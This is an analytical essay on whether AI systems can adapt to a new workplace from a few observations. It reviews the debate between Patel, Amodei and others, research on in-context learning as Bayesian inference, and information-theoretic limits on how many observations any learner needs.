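# Can advanced AI learn each new site from a few observations?

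## The claim that every site must be learned slowly, and the reply

Most work happens at a particular place, and places differ. Two hospitals of the same size may prepare their samples differently, use different names for the same test, and trust different people to approve an unusual order. An AI system that performs well at one hospital can perform badly at the other until it learns how the second differs. People who forecast the effects of AI disagree sharply about how long that learning must take.

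The disagreement matters for AI risk because it affects how quickly a capable system could gain practical power. If each new place takes months to learn, even a very capable system gains that power one workplace at a time, where people can see it happening, and its early failures give some warning. Some writers go further and argue that no AI can become good at solving real problems from inside a data centre, because the problems come only from slow and expensive contact with the world. They consider this good news. If a new place takes only a few hours to learn, ignorance of local conditions would barely hold a capable system back, though lack of permission, money or hardware still might.

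A site is one particular place of work, such as a hospital, a codebase or a family's kitchen, with its own equipment, people, records and habits. A site difference is a fact that is true of one site but not another and changes what the right action is, such as the colour of the pipe that carries acid. Wall colour rarely counts, because it rarely affects what someone should do. Some site differences are recorded in manuals and databases. Others are tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often could not fully state if asked.

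A language model can absorb such facts in two ways, through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning is further training, here on data from one site, and it changes the model's weights. These are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they normally stay fixed once people start using it. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and changes the model's behaviour only through its context. The context is the text, images and records the model receives while it works, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, a model given five of a firm's old invoices with the codes its clerks assigned may code a sixth in the same way. Learning from a handful of examples like this is called few-shot learning.

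Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praise or correction typed into a chat does not change a model's weights. This helps protect the model, since malicious users could easily corrupt one that updated on every remark. But it also means that whatever the model picked up is lost when the session ends, unless something saves it. What is missing is continual learning, which is improvement that accumulates over weeks or months of work without loss of earlier skills.

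### The case for slow learning

David Hugh-Jones made the general case in *Training AI will take longer than you think*, published in his newsletter Wyclif's Dust in October 2025. He thinks neural networks can probably do anything humans can, but he doubts they can be trained to do it all quickly. Predicting the next word of internet text made models fairly good at many things at once because the text covers so many subjects. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training rewards success, lacks this breadth. Tasks with checkable answers are scarce and expensive to make, and practice at one job, such as plumbing, does little to improve a model at another, such as actuarial work.

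Tacit knowledge makes this worse. Hugh-Jones takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and he points out that nobody knows much about how such knowledge carries over from one setting to another. Would an AI with a good lawyer's tacit skills have a head start as a doctor? Would a town planner's skills in Leeds serve in Bristol, or a trader's at one hedge fund serve at another with a different approach? People spend years specialising, so he expects much the same of AI, and pictures its progress as a "slow grind" through one domain after another. He adds that this could hold even for an AI smarter than any human, because a very clever person who changes jobs still has to learn the new one. Hence his distinction between "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, and "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

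Some of the moves in Hugh-Jones's examples require much more learning than others, though. Going from law to medicine takes a second degree, but a planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol does not start again as a novice, because the national planning law and professional training are the same and only the local plan, councillors and streets are new. If human careers are a guide, learning a new profession should be slow and learning a new site within the same profession should be fairly quick, and only the second is per-site learning. He also grants that a reader of an internet forum develops, from text alone, a sense of its culture that they can't put into words, which is tacit knowledge acquired without practice.

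Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives a sharper example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel does not dispute this, but says someone would have to build one training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, and so on, which would not be worth the effort. He argues that human workers are valuable because they don't need this done for them. They can generalise from a verbal correction or from something they notice themselves.

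Patel finds indirect evidence in AI companies' spending on purpose-built practice environments, which teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending would be a waste if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they aren't. He accepts that it makes sense to train a model once in tools that everybody uses. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to the company, and he saw no robust and efficient way for the models of December 2025 to learn that part.

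His own experience is more mixed than his conclusion. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he reports spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but they improve after he tells it so and rewrites a paragraph. The model loses this understanding when the session ends, so his complaint is about retention. The anecdote favours the other side on how many observations a model needs, since this one began adapting to his taste after a few corrected paragraphs.

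Patel also offers the analogy of a saxophone teacher who lets each student make one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and gives the next student, who has never played either, written notes on what went wrong. He argues that no notes would ever be good enough. He repeated the point in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only leave files for their next session. The analogy suits a physical skill learned from scratch, but much site knowledge is more like knowing that a particular saxophone has a sticking key, which a competent player can learn from written notes.

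The claim that every site must be learned slowly is not an argument for lasting safety. Patel, its best-known proponent, does not offer it as one, and he expects slow learning to end abruptly. He predicts AGI within a decade or two and thinks it will fit into firms more easily than a new employee does, since it could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes and copy whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job on site as readily as a person. He thought such a system might quite rapidly become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms, because its copies could pool what they learned. He does expect some warning, because companies would release early, broken versions first.

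### The reply

In a passage that Patel quotes with approval, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join a new economy immediately, and says that an AGI will be able to do the same things. New technologies take decades to spread through an economy, but an educated and enterprising newcomer takes years at most to join one, and perhaps only months or weeks. Such a person still needs some training on the job, but actively looks for what there is to know. Byrnes adds that evolution produced a single brain design that can learn either farming or architecture, and that the same person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours.

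One critic replied that the median immigrant does not adapt this fast. Someone who arrives as a managing director at a large bank and is soon running an important desk is one in ten thousand, the critic said, and doing odd jobs is a different kind of integration. This is a fair description of immigrants, but it weakens the argument less, because the argument needs only some humans to adapt this fast. The best software learner can be copied, unlike the banker. A bigger problem for anyone who cites Byrnes in defence of current systems is that he does not think language models are learners of this kind and doubts they ever will be. He expects such learners to come from a different type of algorithm.

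Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another safety researcher, thinks there is very little to learn at a new site. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and in that time they learn both the general skills of the profession and the particulars of the post. A broadly trained model arrives with the general skills, so it mostly has to learn who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. He thinks that anyone who bets on such particulars mattering a great deal is betting against the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computation keep beating specialised ones.

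Two of his critics' objections survive his answers. The first is that a model still needs the particulars, however few they are, namely internal documents, private preferences and the record of what colleagues have already tried. The second is that the model has to store them. One instance can pass its context to another only until the receiving window is full, and training many sites' lessons into one set of weights risks overwriting older ones. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that a summary is usually enough, since most contexts compress well and only something like a random password does not. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on how much of the six months to three years goes to learning the profession and how much to learning the particular job, which nobody in the exchange measured.

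Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most direct claim about existing models. In February 2026 he told Patel, in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, that in-context learning resembles human learning on the job but is somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens of context. He thought broad training plus in-context learning might be enough for AI systems that transform the economy, though he allowed that gaps might remain. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His company sells such systems, which is a reason to seek measurements as well as his impressions.

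Patel pressed Amodei with the example of his video editors, who come to understand his taste and audience over many months. Patel said a model picks clips from a transcript at perhaps seven out of ten, and he has no ongoing way to bring it up to nine. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable system would look through the history of edits, read how viewers responded, and ask Patel and his staff questions. They also argued over codebases, which hold in writing much of what a newcomer needs. Patel spoke of contexts of ten or a hundred million tokens for six months of experience, and said users already see quality fall in very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem that requires training at the longer length and then finding the memory to serve the model at that length.

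Both sides may be overestimating how much an AI has to take in about a new site. An editor's six months there contain a great deal of material, but most of it is irrelevant to the next cut. The details that set the site apart might fill a few pages, if someone could identify them in advance.

Amodei also answered the argument from spending. He said companies build practice environments for breadth, from which general ability follows, and are not trying to cover every skill, just as they did not collect internet text to cover every sentence. A reader of Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site proposed a test of this idea. If practice in many environments teaches a model how to learn, then models with more of it should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once in use, with no further training. If they don't, Patel is right. Another reader there explained slow adoption differently, saying that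 models looked far less useful for programming before engineers built good software around them, and that most other occupations may still lack such software.

### Two claims that need separating

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The narrower claim is that the language models available at a given date adapt poorly to a new workplace and keep little of what they learn there. The broader claim is that any learner, however able, must take a long time at each new site. Evidence for the narrower claim goes out of date quickly, and even current evidence for it would not establish the broader one.

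Patel and Byrnes hold the narrower claim and reject the broader one. Amodei largely rejects both. Of these writers, only Hugh-Jones defends anything like the broader claim, and he says merely that it might be true.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed set out the "big world hypothesis", the hypothesis that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations of it need continual updating. If that is right, learning never finishes, but it does not follow that every site must be learned slowly. An agent that spent twenty minutes each morning catching up with its site would satisfy the hypothesis.

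Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, addressed the narrower claim in a reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He suggested that people at work mostly notice whether something went well or badly and then adjust, learning a lot from each instance. He thinks AIs are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each update, but that both are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

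The broader claim has a better basis in the site itself. A commenter on Patel's December essay imagined a large collective of AI agents that needs a thousand times more data than a person to learn a skill, yet learns it sooner because tens of thousands of copies collect data at once. But the commenter thought such a collective could not learn to win a war, since it cannot send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

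A learner with experience of ten thousand offices knows what offices tend to be like and which questions to ask on arrival, but it has to get the answers for a new office from that office. This takes seconds if the answer is in a folder. If the answer depends on how a planning committee will vote in the spring, even the smartest learner can only forecast the vote until then.

### What makes adaptation cheap

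Whether quick adaptation removes the barrier therefore depends on what it takes to obtain the observations as well as on how capable the learner is. Four requirements matter, and they can vary independently.

The number of observations needed depends on the method and on how much the learner already expects about sites of that kind. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel estimates that models in training use data about a millionth as efficiently as humans do. He then gives the optimists' answer, that training happens once for everybody, so what counts is efficiency within a session, which has clearly been improving. Updating the weights of a model in use still takes a lot of data. The code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor does learn continuously, but from more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any single site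 produces, and it learns the same thing for all its users.

Each observation also costs money and takes time. If a learner needs *n* observations, each costing *c* and taking time *d*, the total cost is *n* × *c*. The total time is *n* × *d* if the observations must happen one after another, but only about *d* if they can all happen at once. Parallel practice is a large part of why software has been so well suited to training agents. A thousand copies of an agent can practise on a thousand copies of a repository, but, as Patel notes, they can't all practise on Amazon's live checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them.

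Mistakes made during learning can also do harm. A model that misjudges Patel's prose annoys him and wastes a few minutes of his time, but if it misjudges which valve isolates a tank, the first error may be the only observation anyone gets. A learner that needs just three mistakes to adapt is quick, but it is still unusable where one mistake is too many. Patel and his critics draw most of their examples from office work and hardly mention this harm.

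Finally, it takes effort to keep what the learner found out and to replace it when the site changes. Notes take the least effort, but they are imperfect. Patel complained in June 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would undo an optimisation he had worked hard for, because the automatic summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Models can also give notes too much weight. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. According to the post, models will probably keep getting better at this.

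Keeping the whole record in context takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses 320 kilobytes for each token in context, but only 0.075 bits of weight storage for each token of training text, a ratio of about 35 million. He therefore wants site knowledge to go back into the weights, for instance by training the model to make the same predictions without the accumulated context as it made with it.

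A computer can serve a site's separate weights efficiently only when it handles many requests with them at the same time. In the August essay, Patel estimates that one large model needs more than about 2,400. A big company with thousands of employees and agents could make that many requests. A person running a private copy alone might use over a hundred times as much computation for the same work, so a village surgery would probably have to rely on notes instead.

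## How a model with fixed weights infers a new site from a few observations

A model that relies on notes has to work out from a few pages of text how a new surgery differs from others. The usual explanation for this ability is that training has already given the model expectations about many kinds of site, and the text narrows down which kind this is.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning famous: it could pick up a new task from a handful of worked examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and three co-authors proposed an explanation called implicit Bayesian inference. A document usually keeps to one subject, so a model predicts the next word better if it can infer the subject. A prompt of worked examples resembles a document whose hidden subject is the task, so the model can infer the task in the same way and needs no separate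 ability to learn from examples.

### The arithmetic of recognising a site

Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move a learner's expectations:

P(site type | observations) ∝ P(site type) × P(observations | site type)

The prior, P(site type), is the probability the learner gives a type before it has any evidence from this site. The likelihood, P(observations | site type), is how probable these observations would be at a site of that type. The learner multiplies the two for each type and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. To predict the next case, it averages the predictions each type implies, weighting each by that type's posterior probability.

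Suppose a model has to assign the charges on a firm's invoices to accounts. At nine firms in ten, clerks put the delivery charge in the same account as the goods on 80% of invoices and enter it separately, as freight, on the other 20%. At the tenth firm, they enter it separately on 80% of invoices. A separate entry is therefore four times as likely on an invoice from the rarer type of firm.

The prior odds are 9 to 1 against the rarer type. Each invoice with a separate entry multiplies the odds for that type by 4, so three multiply them by 64. The odds are then 64 to 9 in favour, a probability of 0.88. The model weights both types by their probability, which gives the next invoice a 73% chance of a separate entry (0.88 × 80% plus 0.12 × 20%), up from 26% before the three invoices.

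Probability of the rarer type, for three different priors:

| Separate entries seen | Prior odds 1 to 9 | Prior odds 1 to a million | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.000004 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 13 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0 |

Even a very rare type takes surprisingly few observations to identify. With prior odds of one in a million, ten observations bring the rarer type to about even odds, and three more make it nearly certain. If it were a thousand times rarer still, only about five more observations would be needed. But if the prior is zero, no number of invoices would help, because zero times anything is zero. The calculation assumes that the invoices are independent. Three that a clerk copied from the same template are closer to one observation than to three.

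The factor of four matters as much as the prior. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris leaves open whether the rule is "capital" or "largest city", since both rules fit both pairs. A prompt that pairs Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "capital". They also tested this on two versions of the language model Qwen3, which had to name the sport that went with each country. The smaller model was 16% accurate when given eight examples that fitted several possible rules, and 56% accurate when given eight that pointed to a single rule. A model about eight times larger scored 20% and 60%. Better examples therefore raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points, while using the larger model raised it by about four.

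### What training supplies and what only the site can

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a simplified setting to show why training can push a model towards Bayesian prediction even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. For each training prompt, a task type, such as straight lines or curves, is chosen at random, followed by a function of that type. The prompt lists inputs with their noisy outputs, and the model has to predict each output from the pairs before it. Memorising one function doesn't help, because the next prompt has a different one. The predictor with the lowest average squared error is the posterior mean, which averages the outputs of all the functions that remain possible, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Training that reduces the error therefore pushes the model towards this Bayesian predictor.

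Wakayama and Suzuki use this to split the model's expected error exactly in two:

in-context error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the ideal Bayesian predictor. Training on more and longer prompts reduces it. The posterior variance measures how much the answer still varies across the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. It is the same for every model, and only more observations from the site can reduce it. After three invoices, for example, even the ideal predictor would give the rarer type of firm a probability of no more than 0.88.

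The theory also predicts that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so it soon becomes negligible. Learning the particular function within that type usually takes longer. For example, a few delivery notes might show that a warehouse shelves its goods by how fast they sell, but they would not give the locations of ten thousand items.

Wakayama and Suzuki checked this with a small network of the GPT-2 design, trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions for which they could compute the ideal answer. The network could often identify the type of function from about three examples. From then on, its error was close to that of a predictor given the type from the start. In a harder test with three types, more noise in the outputs slowed the identification.

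These results rest on conditions that a real site may not meet. They require a finite list of task types, a new task drawn from the same mixture as the training tasks, and examples that are independent once the task is fixed. Each example must also, on average, be evidence against every wrong type, so the theorem does not apply to two types of site whose records look the same. The split into two errors holds for any model under squared error, but the bound on how fast training closes the Bayes gap covers only a simplified version of the transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that gives every example equal weight.

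A site can also present familiar tasks with unfamiliar inputs, as when a clinic's patients are much older than those in the training data. Under the theory, the Bayes gap can then grow by at most an amount proportional to the size of the shift. More observations from the clinic would not necessarily reduce the gap, because it comes from the model's inference.

### How the mix of training tasks sets the speed

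The prior comes from training data, so the choice of data affects which sites a model recognises quickly. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound on how far the posterior still is, on average, from the true task. Leaving out a smaller term, it is:

average distance ≤ constant × log(1 / prior of the true task) ÷ number of examples

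Rarity makes little difference in the invoice table because its effect is logarithmic. The bound falls more slowly than Wakayama and Suzuki's exponential rate because it also covers tasks that differ by degree. A model can quickly pick the right item from a short list, but it needs many readings to estimate precisely how fast a machine returns to its set point.

The number of examples a model needs to infer an unusual task depends heavily on how often such tasks appeared in training. Suppose tasks vary along a single scale and the new one lies far from the typical value. If the training tasks followed a bell curve, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the distance, so a task ten times as far out needs about a hundred times as many. If they followed a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme tasks are rare but still occur, the number grows only with the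 logarithm of the distance.

A model needs more distinct training tasks to generalise well when the distribution of those tasks is heavy-tailed. In Azizian and Hasan's regression experiments with unlimited training tasks, heavy-tailed training improved performance on unusual tasks but worsened it on typical ones. With few training tasks, the advantage on unusual tasks disappeared. The model needed still more training tasks when observations depended strongly on earlier ones. In one test with strong dependence, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, while the same cut barely changed the error when the dependence was weak.

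The bound describes an ideal Bayesian predictor, and Azizian and Hasan assume that a large and well-trained transformer comes close to one. The bound also requires the true task to have a prior probability above zero, since otherwise some error remains however many examples the model receives. Their experiments are all numerical, so applying the result to workplaces is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model trained on data that included plenty of odd workshops and badly run offices should adapt faster to another unusual workplace than a model trained on tidy, typical firms.

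A firm may be able to supply a prior in the context instead of relying on the one from general training. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) gave their model 20 datasets from sibling tasks, with 50 examples in each, and then a few examples of the target task. In linear regression, its predictions almost matched those of a standard statistical method that had the same data and the correct equations. When the sibling tasks came from outside the range used in training, the model did better than that method as long as there were few examples of the target task.

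A chain of clinics might do something similar by giving a model the records of twenty existing branches and the first few from the new one. But Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences in exactly this format, and their main tests had only eight input variables. Their results don't show whether a general language model would use the existing branches' records equally well.

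### Whether language models follow the rule

The small networks in these studies were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested general-purpose language models instead. One test was twenty questions, with animals as the answers. In the other, ProteinWorld, the model chose experiments and used the results to classify imaginary proteins. The names were invented and the probabilities random, so the model could not have learned the answers from its training data. At each step the researchers compared the model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the same evidence.

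The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they approximated the posterior closely even on problems that have no exact formula.

Bayes' rule therefore describes what training tends towards better than it describes what a language model does when it answers immediately. Earlier studies reviewed by Filbry and colleagues found, for instance, that models weight evidence differently depending on its position in the context, which is a mistake if the examples are independent. This matters less for an agent that can reason at length and run code. However, the model in ProteinWorld received a complete list of possible classes. At a real workplace, the model has to draw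 up its own list of what the site might be like, and perfect arithmetic won't help if the list leaves out the right possibility.

### Does the model only retrieve what it already knows?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that choosing from a list isn't learning. On this view, in-context learning only retrieves tasks from training and would fail at a really new site.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) looks inside small networks to find out which of the two they do. The networks were two-layer transformers trained to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states (ten of them here), and the odds of each next state depend only on the current one.

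The objection was right when the training set contained few chains. The network used the sequence to identify which training chain had produced it, then used the probabilities for that chain stored in its weights, so it failed on new chains. Above a certain number of chains, training abruptly produced a different procedure. The network searched the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and counted what had followed them. This procedure works for new chains, and Gibson and colleagues found that its predictions were as good as the evidence in the sequence allowed.

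Between the two thresholds, some networks generalised for a while and then switched to memorising as training continued. Above the higher threshold, they kept the general method indefinitely. So the objection holds only for models trained too narrowly, at least in these tiny networks. Retrieval does have an advantage where it applies, because a network can recognise a known chain from a shorter sequence than it needs to work out a new one.

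The new chains did come from the same random process as the training chains, so each was a new example of a familiar kind. Most new workplaces are too. No model has trained on a dental practice that opens next month, but that practice will resemble existing ones.

Real language models have a mixed record with knowledge that is entirely new to them. *CL-bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that a model can solve only by learning something from the 500 accompanying contexts. The best model in its February tests, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.1, so the figure is a poor guide to the current limit, but it shows that a model can have all the necessary information in its context and still fail to use it.

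Sometimes only the name is new. A firm might call its scheduling program by another product's name, or use a common word in its own sense. Tong and colleagues simulated this by giving a large Qwen3 model addition problems with the wrong symbol. When every example used × to mean "add", the model's probabilities for the correct digits fluctuated at first, then settled as examples accumulated. When the symbol varied between ×, / and –, the probabilities still jumped after dozens of examples. According to their theory, a single odd name sets the model back by a fixed amount of evidence, which further examples soon outweigh, but a new odd name in every example sets it back further each time. Local jargon should therefore be a small obstacle wherever people use it consistently.

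### Building an unfamiliar task from familiar parts

This leaves tasks to which the model gives no prior probability at all. Tong and colleagues analysed these in October 2026. The posterior stays at zero after any number of examples, as in the last column of the table, so the model can never recognise such a task as a whole. But an agent can still carry it out by following a plan in which every step is familiar. At each step it faces a task with a prior above zero, which it can identify from examples of that step, and it then passes the result on to the next. The error of the whole plan is at most the sum of the errors of its steps:

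total error ≤ sum over all steps of (*β* × e^(−*αN*) + *ε*)

Here *N* is the number of worked examples. *α* is high if each example clearly distinguishes the step from other tasks. *β* covers difficulties that don't depend on *N*, such as how rare the step was in training. *ε* is how far the model departs from ideal inference, and extra examples won't necessarily reduce it. *α*, *β* and *ε* can all differ from step to step.

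Because errors add up, a plan of twenty steps with a 1% error rate each can be wrong up to 20% of the time. A single step with a 30% error rate can make a plan wrong up to 30% of the time, even if every other step is perfect. Breaking a task into smaller steps helps only while the smaller steps are easier to recognise, because each extra step adds another chance of error.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on six-digit addition and then tested it on seven-digit addition. One plan used only six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step to combine the results, and the model had trained on 10,000 examples of each. Its confidence in the correct result stayed fairly steady from step to step. The other plan required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model could not do reliably. With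 that plan, its confidence fluctuated more and it did worse than when it answered without a plan.

This is modest evidence for composition at a workplace. The researchers wrote the plans, so the test does not show whether an agent would find a good plan by itself. They also fine-tuned the model beforehand to make the parts familiar. Still, much office work consists of familiar steps. A hospital's unusual admission procedure may consist of looking up a record, filling in a form and getting a signature, all of which a broadly trained model can do. Composition would fail if one step involved an unfamiliar kind of device, or if the agent could not find out the order of the steps.

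### Why later observations help less

The theory so far suggests that a model should keep improving as it gets more observations. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how efficiently it does so. They trained small GPT-2-style networks to predict the output of random wave-shaped functions from noisy examples. For these functions, they could calculate the best possible prediction at every point. They then compared how many examples the networks and the ideal Bayesian learner needed to reach a given accuracy.

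To reach modest accuracy, which took about 19 examples on average, the network needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal. For the highest accuracy it reached, it needed about 45% more. It also did worse than simpler statistical methods that pick one model and fit it. At high accuracy targets, in about a fifth of cases, the network missed the target even with three times as many examples as the best of those methods. Its error kept falling with more examples, but more slowly than it could have.

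The split between Bayes gap and posterior variance explains this pattern. Suppose the ideal learner's error after *t* observations is 1/*t*, and the network's error is always 0.01 higher. To get the error down to 0.1, the ideal learner needs 10 observations and the network needs 12. To get it down to 0.02, the ideal learner needs 50 and the network needs 100. The network never reaches 0.01. A small fixed shortfall hardly matters when there is little evidence, but it makes up most of the network's error once an ideal learner would be nearly certain.

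Joo and Klabjan argue that the inefficiency is built into in-context learning and that larger models will not remove it. When they made the networks up to three times larger in each dimension, or trained them on prompts up to four times as long, the shortfall shrank but still did not vanish as examples accumulated. However, their proof assumes that the shortfall never drops below some minimum once the context is long enough, which is the point in dispute. Their networks are also tiny compared with commercial language models, which can calculate with code. The results are good evidence that a fixed network's unaided predictions lose efficiency, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can run a proper statistical fit on its observations.

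Language models can lose accuracy as well as efficiency as their context grows. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) describes tests in which models had to find information in lines of code or transaction logs. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of lines grew. Letting the models reason for longer helped when the context was short, but made almost no difference when it was long.

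Extra examples can also reduce accuracy. *AdapShot* (2026) describes a method for choosing how many examples to put in the prompt instead of using a fixed number. A model with 32 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer 86% of the time with about 60 chosen examples, but 68% with a fixed set of 256. More evidence would not lower an ideal Bayesian learner's accuracy on average, so the loss comes from how the model uses its context. Until models improve at this, an agent at a new site may do better with a few dozen well-chosen records than with the whole archive.

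## The fewest observations any learner needs

These losses come from how today's models use their evidence, so a better model might avoid them. But even a perfect reasoner needs a minimum amount of information from a site. That minimum depends on the site and the available measurements, so it can be calculated without knowing anything about the learner.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a control panel has ten hidden switches, each either on or off, and all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations are equally likely. A learner that can ask only yes-or-no questions can at best halve the possibilities with each answer, so it needs at least ten answers. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer provides one bit of information if both answers were equally likely, and identifying one of *M* equally likely configurations takes log₂ *M* bits.

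Errors raise the count. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it is worth only 0.53 bits:

1 − *H*(0.1) = 0.53, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Ten bits then take about 19 answers (10 ÷ 0.53). Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a learner that is searching for a position in an ordered list and sometimes gets wrong directions. They prove that no reliable method can do much better than this rate when the list is long. Being right 95% of the time takes extra answers. A method from the 1970s that they describe needs on average at most (10 + log₂ 20 + log₂ 9) ÷ 0.53, or about 33 answers. The 20 comes from the permitted error rate of one in twenty, and the 9 from the 9-to-1 odds that any one answer is right. A learner that asked each of ten questions seven times and took the majority answer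 would need 70 answers.

Fano's inequality covers a learner that stops early. If it has collected only part of the information it needs, it must be wrong at least a certain share of the time, however well it reasons:

probability of error ≥ 1 − (bits collected + 1) ÷ log₂ *M*

After ten of the unreliable answers, the learner has at most 5.3 bits of information, so by Fano's inequality it will name the wrong configuration at least 37% of the time. Even the best learner will actually be wrong 65% of the time, because it gets all ten switches right only when all ten answers are correct, which happens 35% of the time. Fano's inequality often gives a loose bound like this, but it applies to any learner and any kind of observation.

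The learner may not need the exact configuration. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version of the inequality for answers that only have to be close enough. If the 1,024 configurations fall into groups of 32 that call for the same action, the learner only has to identify the group, which takes five bits. A good prior also helps. If nine panels in ten have the same configuration, a learner that first asks whether a panel has it needs two questions on average, although it needs eleven at an unusual panel.

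A single observation can also carry far more than one bit. If a warehouse keeps ten thousand items in ten thousand places, specifying which item is where takes about 118,000 bits. Nobody could ask that many yes-or-no questions, but the same information fits in a 15-kilobyte file. The minimum number of observations is therefore hardly an obstacle where someone has already recorded the facts.

### Why small differences take many observations

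Other facts about a site show up only as rates. Suppose a manufacturing process normally yields 90% good units, and a learner wants to know whether the yield at this plant is different. Each unit it inspects is a small piece of evidence. Relative entropy is the average amount of evidence per observation when one possibility is true and the learner is comparing it with another. For a true yield *p* and a rival yield *q*, it is:

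*D* = *p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

If the true yield is 50%, each bad unit multiplies the odds in favour of 50% over 90% by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1), and each good unit multiplies them by 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per unit is 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.511. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 6 units (3.00 ÷ 0.511).

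If the true yield is 92%, each good unit multiplies the odds by only 1.022 and each bad unit multiplies them by 0.8. One bad unit cancels about ten good ones. The average gain in log odds per unit is 0.92 × 0.02198 − 0.08 × 0.2231 = 0.00237, so reaching 20 to 1 now takes about 1,260 units.

| True yield, compared with 90% | Average evidence per unit | Units needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.511 | about 6 |
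| 80% | 0.0444 | about 67 |
| 92% | 0.00237 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,230 |

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a test needs at least ln(1 ÷ *α*) ÷ *D* observations on average if it always detects a real difference eventually and raises a false alarm with probability at most *α*. The averages in the table are this minimum for *α* = 1/20. The proof holds for distributions of any shape, but it assumes that the observations are independent and that the process stays the same throughout.

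Halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of units needed, as the last two rows show. Extra certainty adds far fewer, since evidence of 1,000 to 1 takes only 2.3 times as many units as evidence of 20 to 1. Very rare events make the number very large. If a fault affects two units in 10,000 at one plant and one in 10,000 at another, telling the plants apart takes about 78,000 units.

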